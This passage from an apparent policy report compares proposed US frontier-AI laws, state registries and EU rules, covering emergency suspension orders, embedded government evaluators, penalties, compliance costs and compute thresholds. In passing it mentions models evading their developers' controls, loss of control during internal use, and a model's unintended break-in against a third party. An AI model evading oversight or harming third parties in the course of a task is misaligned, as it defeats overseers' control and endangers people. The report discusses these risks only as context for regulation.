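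The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, raises the alternative of government assessment in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), its comments on another plan for pre-release assessment. It notes that there are only about five frontier laboratories, which a government team might assess faster and more independently than a private industry that investors would have to build from nothing.

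Andrew Freedman of the non-profit Fathom, quoted by Capitol Releases, wants a competitive market of verifiers "accountable for real-world outcomes". The July bill delivers only part of this. A verifier could lose its licence if models it had assessed turned out to be unsafe, unless it had identified the problem and the company had ignored its advice. But victims of a catastrophe could sue a licensed verifier only for wilful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Some protection is probably necessary, since few firms would accept unlimited liability for a disaster. The drawback is that a careless verifier risks little beyond its business, while each developer chooses and pays the firm that assesses it.

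### Who could stop a run or a release

The July bill would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk much as New York's law does. "Development" includes training, so the Secretary could halt a training run.

Suppose the Secretary serves a provisional order on our developer on 1 April, a month into its run. The order needs only a preliminary determination. The Secretary must normally give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but can skip this step if the danger is too imminent to allow it. The developer has until 11 April to ask for a hearing, and if it asks that day, the Secretary must decide by 11 May. The provisional order expires after 45 days, on 16 May.

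To keep the run stopped, the Secretary must issue a final order before that date, with a written finding that explains the facts and reasons. A final order issued on 15 May would last 90 days, until 13 August. The Secretary could then renew it for up to 90 days at a time, with a new finding for each renewal. An order would also apply to models that the developer later trained largely on the suspended model's output, so the developer could not avoid it by distillation.

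These limits give developers much more protection than Anthropic had in June. The government must state what would end the order and show at the hearing that adequate evidence supports the order. The protection is still incomplete, because the Secretary appoints the hearing officer and courts normally can't review a provisional order until a final one replaces it. In our example, the developer might wait six weeks before it could go to court.

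Officials would struggle to find out about a training run in time to halt it. Under the bill, they get no notice of runs, and licensed verifiers watch only the very large developers. The Secretary could halt our developer's run in April only if someone, perhaps an employee, had told the government about it.

The July bill would also prevent a repeat of the June withdrawal, at least on some grounds. Its emergency procedure would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could ask a court to strike down any other restriction imposed for that reason. Officials could presumably still use export controls against a serious but less urgent danger, so they might face fewer limits when responding to the smaller risk and would have good reason to avoid calling a risk imminent.

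Under S. 2938, by contrast, a developer could not release a model unless it took part in the testing programme, but a developer that cooperated fully could release its model even after a poor result. In this report's terms, that is compulsory pre-release review without a veto.

The MONITOR Act would create a full licensing system, requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalize the administration's current approach. If officials did nothing, a model would stay off the market under the MONITOR Act, so an understaffed regulator would delay releases. Under the July FRONTIER Act the model would go on sale, so an understaffed regulator would miss dangerous models.

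### Penalties

S. 2938 would fine a developer at least $1 million for each day it broke the rules. The July FRONTIER Act sets several levels:

- $10,000 a day for operating without a current registration;
- up to $1 million per violation for breaking the duties on transparency, audits, incidents or verification, with each day counted separately;
- up to $10 million per violation per day for disobeying an emergency order, and up to ten years in prison for anyone who does so wilfully.

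A developer that stayed off the register for a year would owe $3.65 million, ten times what New York's daily fines would total. Because other violations are also counted by the day, a developer that published its safety framework 100 days late could owe up to $100 million, while New York's maximum for a first violation is $1 million. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the fines for a single violation lasting about ten months would equal the EU's maximum of 3% of turnover.

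Besides imposing civil penalties, the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Under it, Hugging Face could presumably have sued OpenAI over the break-in without showing that anyone at OpenAI intended it. A fine depends on an official bringing a case, but a victim can sue even when the regulator is slow or friendly to the company. The Institute for Security and Technology considers liability for severe harm the backstop that would give other duties consequences, but also the hardest part to turn into a workable standard.

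### Whether state laws would survive

The July FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the clause was aimed at laws like those of California, New York and Illinois. States could still have regulated how people use AI, protected children and set rules for their own purchases.

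The bill's wording left some doubt about whether it would override existing state laws. The Foundation for American Innovation, a technology think tank that supports the bill, says it would override *new* state laws. But the bill would also forbid states to "enforce" such obligations, and Trahan's office named three laws that governors had already signed, so New York's register would probably have been overridden too.

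The revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act would all leave stronger state laws in force. Rep. Sara Jacobs called the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Maloy, its Republican sponsor, also wants Utah and other states to be able to set their own safeguards. Six months earlier, the main bipartisan draft in the House included a three-year override of state laws.

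If state laws stay in force, a developer could have to file nearly the same list of owners with the federal government, New York and Illinois. Congress could avoid most of this duplication by making states accept a copy of the federal form, while letting them keep any requirement that federal law lacks.

### Government evaluators inside the companies

The SAFE AI Act is the US proposal closest to a supervised training environment. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies released them or used them internally. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

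Our developer finishes training in May and wants its engineers to use the model over the summer. Under the July FRONTIER Act they could start at once, and officials might read about it months later, whereas the SAFE AI Act would have the evaluators test the model first. Testing before internal use matters most for theft and loss of control, which can happen while a model is only in internal use.

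The arrangement is compulsory and offers no relief from other rules, so it is not a sandbox. It is also weaker than a licence to train, because the tests come before a model is used and the March run could begin without anyone's approval.

But another part of the draft does cover training. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, require developers to keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs" to frontier models. The most obvious input is computation, so CAISI could presumably cap the size of a training run. It could also require specific levels of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would let it ban fully automated AI research. They call the draft the first bill to deal directly with the pace of AI development.

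Evaluators on site could find out whether a developer was keeping to such a limit, because they could ask an engineer why a run is still going instead of relying on the company's reports, as an outside regulator does. That access makes their independence important. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum with more than 100 signatories, asks that evaluators inside companies keep control of what they publish and disclose conflicts of interest, and that each company admit several organisations with different expertise. The letter concerns private evaluators. Government staff would find it easier to stay financially independent but perhaps harder to publish, because the current framework is so secretive.

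The main weakness of the SAFE AI Act is its timetable. The Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would not begin for 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues call "a very, very long wait". A developer could complete four to nine training runs in that time if each took two to four months. The July FRONTIER Act would also have taken about 18 months to bring in its verifiers. It gave the Under Secretary 180 days to write the licensing rules, and companies then had a year from the first licence to hire a verifier.

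### What developers and safety groups want

Many company leaders now ask for outside supervision. The evaluators' letter cites public calls for embedded evaluators from Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft. In September, Schiff (2026) welcomed the idea of independent monitors in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, but argued that the law should require every company to have them. The strongest argument for a statute is that a company that admits evaluators voluntarily can ask them to leave when they find a problem that would be expensive for the company, and its competitors may never admit any.

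Anthropic has written its own bill. Politico obtained the confidential draft in October, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises it. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's controls. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would examine companies periodically and report any such risk within 72 hours. The draft would also override some state laws. A spokesperson said it contained "sensible policies" that the company had promoted since June.

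Safety advocates reacted angrily to the draft. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make preventing a dangerous release legally harder than it is today. Four days after the leak, Anthropic said it would revise the draft, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

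The complaint about making releases harder to prevent also applies, in part, to the July FRONTIER Act. That bill also reserved federal intervention for imminent risks above the same two thresholds and would have limited the president's other powers in such cases. Anthropic has an obvious interest in a narrow rule, having lost two products for 19 days under a broad one. But a company can in good faith want officials to explain themselves before they withdraw its models, and a statute could give the government wider grounds for action while also setting deadlines and providing a right of appeal.

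The July bill had support outside the industry. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had criticised the June draft, endorsed it after the sponsors made changes, according to a statement from Trahan's office on Capitol Releases. Amodei had earlier called a ten-year ban on state AI rules "too blunt" and urged Congress to make developers disclose their testing methods, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

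### The argument over licensing

The case for licensing is that an emergency order may come too late. Such an order requires evidence that a catastrophe is close, and by then the developer may have published the model's parameters or a thief may have copied them. A licence requires the developer to show beforehand that the model is safe enough. Since the government has already taken models off the market, a licensing law might even give developers more certainty than they have now.

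The best argument against requiring government approval before release is that no test can yet support the decision. Evaluators can find dangerous abilities in a model, but they can't tell when they have tested enough to call it safe. An official who must approve or refuse would be guessing, and would probably refuse too often after an accident and approve too easily after a long period without one. A private verifier deciding whether a model's benefits outweigh its risks would have the same problem, though a verifier's mistake would not by itself keep a useful model from the public.

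In practice, the choice could depend on staffing. The Institute for Security and Technology observes that a requirement for assessment before release can be enforced only to the extent that CAISI can keep up with new models. An overworked office might grant licences automatically, which would protect nobody, or months late, which would invite political pressure to abolish the system. Emergency powers need fewer staff from day to day, so Congress could bring them into force first and add approval later if the tests improve. The SAFE AI Act partly follows that order.

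None of these proposals is close to becoming law. Any bill the current Congress has not passed when it ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. Democrats will control the next Congress, which may help the sponsors when they reintroduce their bills, but the bills would still need President Trump's signature or two-thirds majorities in both chambers.

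## What registration and supervision cost companies and governments

A company that trains frontier models spends thousands of dollars to file a form and millions to test a model, and it can lose tens of millions if it has to wait a month before selling the model. People who argue about the burden of AI laws often quote a figure for one of these costs as if it covered the others. A licensing law can impose all three, so the bills in Congress that require approval could cost developers far more than a registry would, even if the forms were identical.

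### The cases side by side

In this table, "unknown" means that there seems to be no public official figure.

| Scheme | Filings | Official cost estimate | Who pays the authority | Possible delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US draft rule, 2024 | Four notices a year, plus answers to questions | 5,000 hours a year, for all companies' answers | Taxpayers | None |
| EU notification | One per model | Unknown | Taxpayers | None |
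| California | Up to four summaries a year; a report with each new model | $2.8 million in the first full year, for two state agencies | Taxpayers | None |
| New York | A statement every two years; up to four summaries a year; a report with each new model | Unknown | Developers | None after filing |
| Illinois | A statement and an audit every year; up to four summaries a year; a report with each new model | Unknown | Developers | None after filing |
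| China, full filing | Two per service, plus updates | Unknown | Unknown | About two months |
| US review before release, 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Up to 30 days |
| EU sandboxes | One application and one plan | Unknown | Taxpayers; large companies may pay for their own place | Up to three months for a place |
| AI Airlock (UK) | One application | £1.2 million a year to run the scheme | Taxpayers | Unknown |

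Only the American draft rule comes with an official figure for the time companies would spend on it. The number of filings can also vary. In California, a developer can submit summaries on a reasonable schedule of its own instead of quarterly, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

### Paperwork

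The draft rule's 5,000 hours work out to 333 hours, or about $50,000, for each of 15 companies. California officials estimated similar hours for a different rule, which covers businesses that use software to make decisions about people. They expected each business to need 240 to 360 hours in the first year, according to AEI's *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US*. At $91.14 an hour, that costs $21,874 to $32,810. The similarity is weak evidence, because the officials extrapolated their hours from experts' estimates for other rules. They also assumed a programmer's wage, while a frontier developer would need lawyers too.

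*Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on national AI capability, puts the cost of training a frontier model this year in the hundreds of millions of dollars. The filing would add less than 0.02% to a $300 million programme. In *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) cite a study which found that the average American firm spends 1.34% of its labour costs on regulatory tasks of every kind. For a developer with 1,000 employees, that would be about 13 average salaries, whereas the draft rule would have taken about a fifth of one person's year.

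O'Keefe and Frazier also cite much larger sums. California estimated the initial cost of complying with its 2018 privacy law at about $55 billion, and rules against financial crime cost companies in the United States and Canada an estimated $61 billion. These totals are high largely because the rules apply to a huge number of businesses and transactions, whereas California's frontier law covers perhaps five to eight large developers.

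The financial-crime figure is more relevant to the registry that McKernon and colleagues designed, which would require buyers to check models much as banks check customers. But a large bank has to check millions of people, while a business would only have to look up a few models on a public list. Those lookups should be cheap unless officials also required every buyer to keep proof of each one.

### The 17% and the €400,000

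The two best-known cost figures in the European debate have almost nothing to do with training runs. CEPS, a Brussels think tank, and two consultancies estimated the cost of the AI Act for the Commission before the law existed. Mueller's *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years* used their numbers in 2021 for the Center for Data Innovation. It claimed that a small firm with a high-risk product would face costs of up to €400,000 and that the Act would add 17% to all spending on AI.

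The think tank CEPS objected in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that the center had misused its study. The 17% figure applied only to high-risk systems, which CEPS assumed were about a tenth of the total. Correcting for that alone would reduce the €31 billion estimate to about €3 billion. The 17% was also calculated for a company that met none of the law's requirements beforehand, but most companies already test whether their products are accurate.

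The €400,000 seems to be the sum of two numbers in the study, €330,000 to set up a quality management system and €71,400 a year to maintain it. The system is a company's internal procedures for designing, checking and documenting products. CEPS's low estimate for setting one up was €193,000. A company that already has one pays much less for its next product.

Mueller defended counting the quality system. Commission staff replied that they had left it out because most companies making AI systems already had one, according to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021). Whether a quality system is an extra cost depends on the company. A medical device maker probably has one already, but the ten-person Lyon start-up from the previous examples probably doesn't. Setting one up would cost the start-up 10% to 17% of its €2 million turnover, and maintaining it another 3.6% every year,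 which is more than the average company pays.

*Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) and *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) still cite 17% and €400,000 as upper limits. Neither figure applies to a developer notifying the Commission of a large model, because the Act requires quality management systems only from providers of high-risk systems.

### Tests and security

The *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), by the non-profit The Future Society, comes closest to an estimate for large models. The non-profit calculated the cost of complying with a strict draft of the Act that the European Parliament had backed. It used interviews with AI companies and evaluators, and the prices of similar checks on cars and medical devices. It assumed that a developer would add five full-time staff at San Francisco salaries for three months to test a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, and that testing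 would take a third longer for each tenfold increase in computation. It also assumed that the model would fail its first external evaluation and need a second.

| Training computation | Extra internal tests | External tests | Documents and quality system | Total | Share of investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | €363,000 | €101,000 | €360,000 | €0.82 million | 1.34% |
| 10^25 FLOP | €483,000 | €138,000 | €360,000 | €0.98 million | 0.42% |
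| 10^26 FLOP | €644,000 | €410,000 | €360,000 | €1.41 million | 0.07% |

The Future Society called these costs negligible and used them to argue for stricter rules. The shares are so small partly because it divided by the price of buying all the chips, which a company can reuse for its next model. Renting chips for a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost roughly $70 million, and €1.41 million is about 2% of that. This would be affordable even if the tests cost several times as much.

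Security is a bigger gap in the estimate. The draft required cybersecurity, but The Future Society priced only tests, documents and the quality system. The final Act's duty to prevent theft could mean stricter access controls, separate networks and guards. This kind of requirement can become expensive, as it has in nuclear power. O'Keefe and Frazier cite estimates that quality rules add 23% to the price of concrete for a nuclear plant and 41% to the price of steel. If security rules raised the price of chips for our developer's run by 10%, the developer would pay about $7 million more, or 140 times the cost of the American filing.

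How much of this cost is due to the law depends on what companies would do without it. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill, reports that Anthropic told legislators the bill would "formalize practices" that it and many other frontier developers already followed. If so, the law adds little to their present costs. But Anthropic also said that without the law, developers might cut back their safety programmes to compete. The law costs a developer that would have made those cuts the money it would have saved, even if it never has to hire anyone new.

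Nobody seems to have published a measurement of what frontier developers spend complying with the laws now in force. Illinois's audits will be especially hard to price. WTTW News' *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* reported that in May a critic told a committee that nothing in the bill would stop "my next-door neighbor" from working as an auditor. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, legislators then tightened the wording, and auditors now need "demonstrated competence", including access to people with expertise in the safety of frontier models. Few people have that expertise, and AI companies are competing to hire them, so competent auditors will probably be expensive.

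### What a month's delay costs

Suppose our developer's new model would earn $1 billion a year, and officials make it wait 30 days before release. At most, it loses $1 billion × 30/365, or $82 million. The loss could be much smaller, depending on what customers do in the meantime:

| What happens during the 30 days | Cost | Compared with a $50,000 filing |
|---|---|---|
| The developer loses all the revenue | $82 million | 1,640 times |
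| It loses the revenue but saves the cost of running the model, which is half of it | $41 million | 820 times |
| Customers use its older model, and it loses only a fifth of the revenue | $16 million | 330 times |
| It earns the same money 30 days later, and capital costs it 10% a year | $8 million | 160 times |

Even the smallest of these costs is far higher than the cost of the tests. Legislators who want to save developers money should therefore worry much more about deadlines for officials than about the length of the form.

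The wait also costs less if it overlaps with work the developer would do anyway. If the developer plans three weeks of its own testing after training and gives officials access on the first day, a 30-day review adds nine days, or at most $25 million. If the review starts after the developer's tests end, it adds the full 30 days.

Removing a model that is already on sale is more expensive, because customers have built products on it and may not come back. The US government kept Anthropic's models off the market for 19 days in June. If each model earned $1 billion a year, that would have cost $52 million in revenue per model.

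The cost of preparing documents is also only part of the burden of environmental review in the United States, because the process takes years. O'Keefe and Frazier cite a 2014 government report that estimated the cost of an average environmental impact statement at $250,000 to $2 million. An average statement took 1,675 days, more than four and a half years. Some of that time would have gone into planning the project anyway, but a frontier model would be obsolete long before such a review ended.

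To justify a loss of $82 million, making developers wait would have to make a $1 billion disaster about eight percentage points less likely, which is implausible for most models. For a $100 billion disaster, a reduction of less than a tenth of a percentage point would be enough. The case for a wait therefore depends mainly on the risk of very large disasters, and on whether 30 days of testing would reveal the danger.

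### Small firms, open models and universities

Compliance costs rise much more slowly than the size of the model. The Future Society estimates that compliance for a training run costs only about 70% more when the run uses a hundred times as much computation. Compliance costs fall from 1.34% of investment to 0.07%, so relative to investment, the burden is 19 times as heavy for the developer of the smaller model.

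Perault and Ramaswamy (2025), in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, argue that complying with regulation is easier for large companies, which have hundreds of lawyers, than for start-ups, which may not have one. They were writing for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in start-ups. They cite a study of Europe's privacy law in which small companies' profits fell by 12% and large companies' by less than 5%. Another study, cited by O'Keefe and Frazier, found that the same law drove about a third of the apps on Google's store out of the market.

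These findings should worry anyone writing a law for all AI products. They are much less relevant to the frontier laws, because New York's register excludes the two-person app makers that the privacy law covers. A company at New York's revenue threshold of $500 million would spend 0.3% of its revenue on compliance if compliance cost $1.5 million a year. Perault and Ramaswamy criticised New York's bill before lawmakers added the revenue test.

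The EU protects small developers less well because its duties for large models have no revenue test. Renting chips for a run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $7 million at the price used earlier. The Future Society's figure of €0.98 million for a model of that size is about 15% of the rental cost, a serious expense for a start-up. O'Keefe and Frazier point to a cost threshold as one remedy. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would initially have covered a model only if its training both took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million.

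Exempting small firms also has a drawback, since a small firm can develop a risky model. The California Chamber of Commerce and the industry groups CCIA and TechNet told legislators that SB 53 should depend on a model's risk instead of its developer's size, and gave DeepSeek as an example of a small company with an influential model. They have a point about risk, but imposing the full duties on small developers would create the costs that Perault and Ramaswamy warn about.

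Universities largely avoid registration and supervision costs for now. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) found fewer than ten developers worldwide with models above 1.5 × 10^25 operations, and argues that compute thresholds exempt research centres even if a law also counts heavy fine-tuning. Many large universities depend on the compute threshold for this exemption, because they have more than $500 million in revenue and a revenue cutoff at that level would not exclude them.

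Developers of open models file the same forms as other developers but have less control over their costs. Once they publish a model's parameters, anyone can modify it, and they could not monitor every modified version. The industry groups asked California to state that a developer's duties do not extend to models that unaffiliated people have substantially changed. The request seems fair, because the developer's costs would otherwise have no limit.

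The developer of an open model also can't avoid a strict state's law by withdrawing from that state. Perault and Ramaswamy point out that a developer could forbid the use of its model in New York and people there would download it anyway. By contrast, when the US Supreme Court upheld a California law on the treatment of pigs in 2023, it noted that farmers could keep separate herds for California or stop selling there. This difference matters little while the three states' laws are so similar, but would matter more if one state became much stricter.

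### What supervision costs the state

California has the most detailed cost figures for a light regime. The governor's budget proposed two posts and $618,000 a year for the Office of Emergency Services to receive incident reports and risk summaries, according to the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026). The Department of Justice would get eight posts, with $2.2 million in the first year and $2.1 million a year after that, to carry out its part of SB 53.

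Together, the two agencies would spend $2.8 million in the first full year, or $350,000 to $560,000 for each of the five to eight large developers. The amount per developer is at least seven times what each company would have spent on paperwork under the American draft rule. Penalties are unlikely to cover the agencies' spending, since a single fine at California's $1 million maximum would cover less than half the Justice Department's yearly cost.

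Cutting a law's duties may not save the government much. In August 2025 the state Justice Department expected to need eight staff and $2 million a year, according to the California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53* (2025). The bill at that time would have required the department to receive incident reports and summaries of yearly audits. Lawmakers later dropped the audits and gave the incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services, but the department still asked for eight posts. It probably needs a minimum number of lawyers and technical staff to enforce the law at all.

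Deciding whether companies are safe costs considerably more. The California Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) reviewed a proposed ballot measure to create a commission that would register frontier companies, certify them every year and sometimes delay increases in their models' abilities. It expected costs in the "tens of millions of dollars" a year, roughly ten times what the state plans to spend on SB 53. The companies would have paid through registration fees and a yearly charge of up to 0.5% of their Californian revenue. A company with $2 billion in Californian revenue could have owed $10 million a year through that charge, not counting the cost of any testing. The measure did not reach the November ballot, according to Ballotpedia's *California Establish AI Safety Commission Initiative (2026)*.

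Two people can log 32 summaries a year from eight companies, but judging the summaries will be as hard for them as for New York's small office. The Institute for Law & AI notes in *AI Will Automate Compliance. How Can AI Policy Capitalize?* that companies often file inaccurate or outdated information and that many agencies lack the resources to hold them to account. The EU's AI Office is better placed, with 36 evaluators, but has more models to cover.

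Storing companies' submissions securely adds to the expense. The industry groups warned that California would need "ironclad safeguards" to keep criminals and foreign governments away from the summaries of internal risk assessments. The budget proposal includes a way to submit the summaries confidentially but gives no separate sum for protecting them. An office with $618,000 a year cannot match the security of the companies whose secrets it holds, so it would be wise not to ask for details its staff lack the skill to use.

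### Ways to cut the burden

The simplest reform is to let a developer file once for several authorities. The laws have enough in common for this to work. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compared nine frameworks, including state bills, the EU's Code of Practice and a proposal by Anthropic, and found that all of them require developers to have a safety framework, publish some of it, assess risks and take measures to reduce them. They differ more in which risks they cover (the EU adds large-scale manipulation and violations of rights, for example), so a shared form would need a common core with extra pages for each authority.

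Developers might save less than one would expect. Suppose a quarterly summary takes 40 hours to write and five hours to adapt and send to each state:

- three separate submissions each quarter take (4 × 40) + (12 × 5) = 220 hours a year;
- a single submission takes (4 × 40) + (4 × 5) = 180 hours a year.

The developer saves 40 hours, or $6,000, but officials could save much more. If each of the three states spends 100 hours reading each summary from eight companies, together they spend 9,600 hours a year. Reviewing each summary once and sharing the results would take 3,200 hours and free the equivalent of about four full-time staff. To share reviews, the states would need a secure common platform, legal permission to exchange confidential reports, and enough trust to rely on one another's work.

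The EU's Digital Omnibus proposal, as set out in a text from the Council of the EU, would move oversight of many AI systems built on general-purpose models to the AI Office. A company with such a system could then deal with one office instead of several national ones, but the AI Office would need enough staff to take over their work.

An authority can also recognise a filing made elsewhere, as New York may do for reports under an equivalent federal rule. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) calls harmonisation between states critical to reducing the burden on developers. Someone must decide when two laws are equivalent, however, and keep checking as they change. Recognition also gives developers a reason to file with the least demanding authority, so states would first have to agree on a minimum standard.

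Officials could accept reports that developers already publish. Anthropic releases a detailed document with each model, and other large developers do something similar. Developers that have signed the EU's Code of Practice also have to report to the AI Office. The Code covers model evaluation, safety and security measures, internal governance and incidents (METR, 2026). A state could take that report and ask only for what is missing. It would still need separate confidential filings on internal use, because published reports usually appear when a model is released. It would also need the right to see passages that the developer had removed.

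O'Keefe and Frazier argue that AI will do much of the compliance work. AI agents could test models, monitor security, write reports, follow changes in the law and correspond with regulators, but they could not guard a data centre, and some tasks would still need human judgement. Ohm (2025), in *Toward Compliance Zero*, expects automation to bring the cost of compliance close to zero. O'Keefe and Frazier expect larger costs to remain, which seems right, since automation doesn't remove waiting periods or the need for secure buildings and hardware.

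Automating such cheap forms would save frontier developers very little. Automated testing could save more, but someone would have to check that the AI running the tests was reliable, particularly if the same company had also built the model being tested. Smaller firms would benefit most, because a compliance team is a heavy fixed cost for them. A government could then extend some duties to these firms without driving them out of the market.

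O'Keefe and Frazier, who say they are usually on opposite sides of the debate over regulating AI, propose that legislatures could pass rules now with an "automatability trigger", so that the rules take effect only when AI tools can do most of the compliance work below a set cost. This would reduce the risk of burdening an industry too early. They also suggest that regulators could treat proper use of such tools as evidence of compliance, and should automate some of their own work because companies could otherwise produce reports far faster than officials could read them.

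If rules take effect only when compliance costs fall to a trigger level, a model may become dangerous first. An AI agent that can find weaknesses in another model may also be able to attack a bank, so the trigger might come too late for the rules that matter most. It suits expensive duties on smaller developers better than incident reports or notices of large training runs, which cost so little that there is no reason to wait. To set the trigger, a legislature would have to know what compliance costs now, and no government seems to have measured that for frontier developers.

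## Whether the triggers keep up as AI changes

The cost of a regime depends on how many models and companies it covers, and those numbers can change a great deal while the law stays the same. When the US Commerce Department published its draft reporting rule in September 2024, no publicly known model had passed the 10^26 FLOP threshold. The first was xAI's Grok-3 in February 2025, according to *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) by Epoch AI, a research institute that estimates how much computation developers use. OpenAI's GPT-4 had passed the EU's lower threshold in March 2023.

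### Counts and forecasts

By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models that it thought took at least 10^25 FLOP to train, and another 22 that it could not rule out. Only two of the 33 had estimates above 10^26: Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10^26. The Opus 4 estimate is speculative, and its range starts at 5 × 10^25. Eight others, including OpenAI's o3, had no numerical estimate. Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26, came out in July 2025.

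There seems to be no newer public count. In September 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run, even though the computation used to train leading language models had grown about fivefold a year since 2020. On that trend, the largest run of July 2026 would have been around 2.5 × 10^27. Growth may have slowed, but developers also publish less about their training than they used to, so the public record probably lacks several very large runs.

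This makes it hard to check the forecasts that Epoch AI, Erben and colleagues, and *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) made last year:

| Threshold | Date | Forecast number of models | Publicly known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | August 2025 to August 2026 | 25 to 2,007 (Erben and colleagues) | 33 in mid-2025 |
| 10^25 | End of 2028 | 103 to 306 (*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*) | |
| 10^26 | Start of 2026 | 10 (Epoch AI) | 3, one of them doubtful |
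| 10^26 | Start of 2027 | About 30 (Epoch AI) | |
| 10^26 | End of 2028 | 45 to 148 (*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*) | |
| 10^26 | 2030 | 235, or 61 to 528 in other scenarios (Epoch AI) | |

Epoch AI's forecast of ten models trained with more than 10^26 operations by the start of 2026 looks high compared with the three on public record. But Brookings' estimate that five to eight companies meet California's size tests implies at least five such models, because each company must have trained one or started to. Erben and colleagues gave a range so wide that almost any count would have fit it.

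In 2024, developers announced about two models a month above the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*. At that pace, the total would be roughly 70 now and 117 by the end of 2028, which is within the forecast range. Stan reported in July that the EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff, which would be about one person for every two models at the current total.

The number of companies grows more slowly. Twelve developers made the 33 models on Epoch AI's list, and OpenAI made eight of them. A register of companies would therefore have had 12 entries, while a rule requiring a notice for each model would have produced 33 notices. Epoch AI counts some versions together, such as DeepSeek's V3 and R1, so the gap would be wider if the law treated every version as a new model.

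### Two opposite errors

A fixed threshold gradually takes in ordinary models because budgets grow. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The $70 million that a run of 10^26 FLOP would have cost in 2024 is 0.7% of that quarter's spending. OpenAI had computing power equivalent to 1.7 million H100 chips at the end of 2025, about 17 times as much as two years earlier, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates. At 40% of peak speed, a million H100s would complete a run at the US threshold in

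10^26 ÷ (10^6 × 10^15 × 0.4) = 250,000 seconds, or about three days.

As chips get cheaper, poorer developers will also reach the triggers. Epoch AI expects the computation that a dollar buys to grow about 1.3-fold a year. At that rate, the $70 million run would cost about $41 million in 2026 and $15 million in 2030, which some universities could afford.

The opposite error comes from better algorithms, which let developers reach a given capability with less computation. If the amount needed falls threefold a year, a capability that took 10^26 FLOP takes, two years later,

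10^26 ÷ 3² ≈ 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

A model far below the US threshold, and barely above the EU's, would then match one that US law had treated as frontier. Nobody knows the true rate. Epoch AI cites estimates from 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold a year, which give very different results:

| Yearly fall in computation needed | What 10^26 FLOP becomes after two years | Time until a tenth is enough |
|---|---|---|
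| 1.8-fold | 3.1 × 10^25 | 3.9 years |
| 3-fold | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.1 years |
| 5.3-fold | 3.6 × 10^24 | 1.4 years |

The 10^26 FLOP threshold dates from October 2023. If training efficiency triples each year, a developer in October 2026 could stay just below the threshold and still match a model that would have taken 2.7 × 10^27 FLOP three years earlier. Erben and colleagues add that breakthroughs tend to come suddenly, and that experiments to measure progress at full scale are too expensive to run.

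Officials can't correct both errors by moving the threshold. Raising it exempts ordinary models but also some capable ones, and lowering it does the reverse. The right direction depends on what the law is for. If officials want early warning of abilities that no model has had before, they need only the largest runs and should raise the threshold as the leading models advance. If they want to know about every model that could help someone make a biological weapon, they have to lower it as algorithms improve, which will also cover many old and harmless models.

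How dangerous a model is also depends on conditions outside it. Heim and Koessler point to the number and skill of potential attackers and how well society can cope with an attack. A model that can find software flaws is less dangerous once defenders have used similar models to fix those flaws, which is a reason to raise a threshold even if capabilities are spreading.

### Why the size of a run says less than it did

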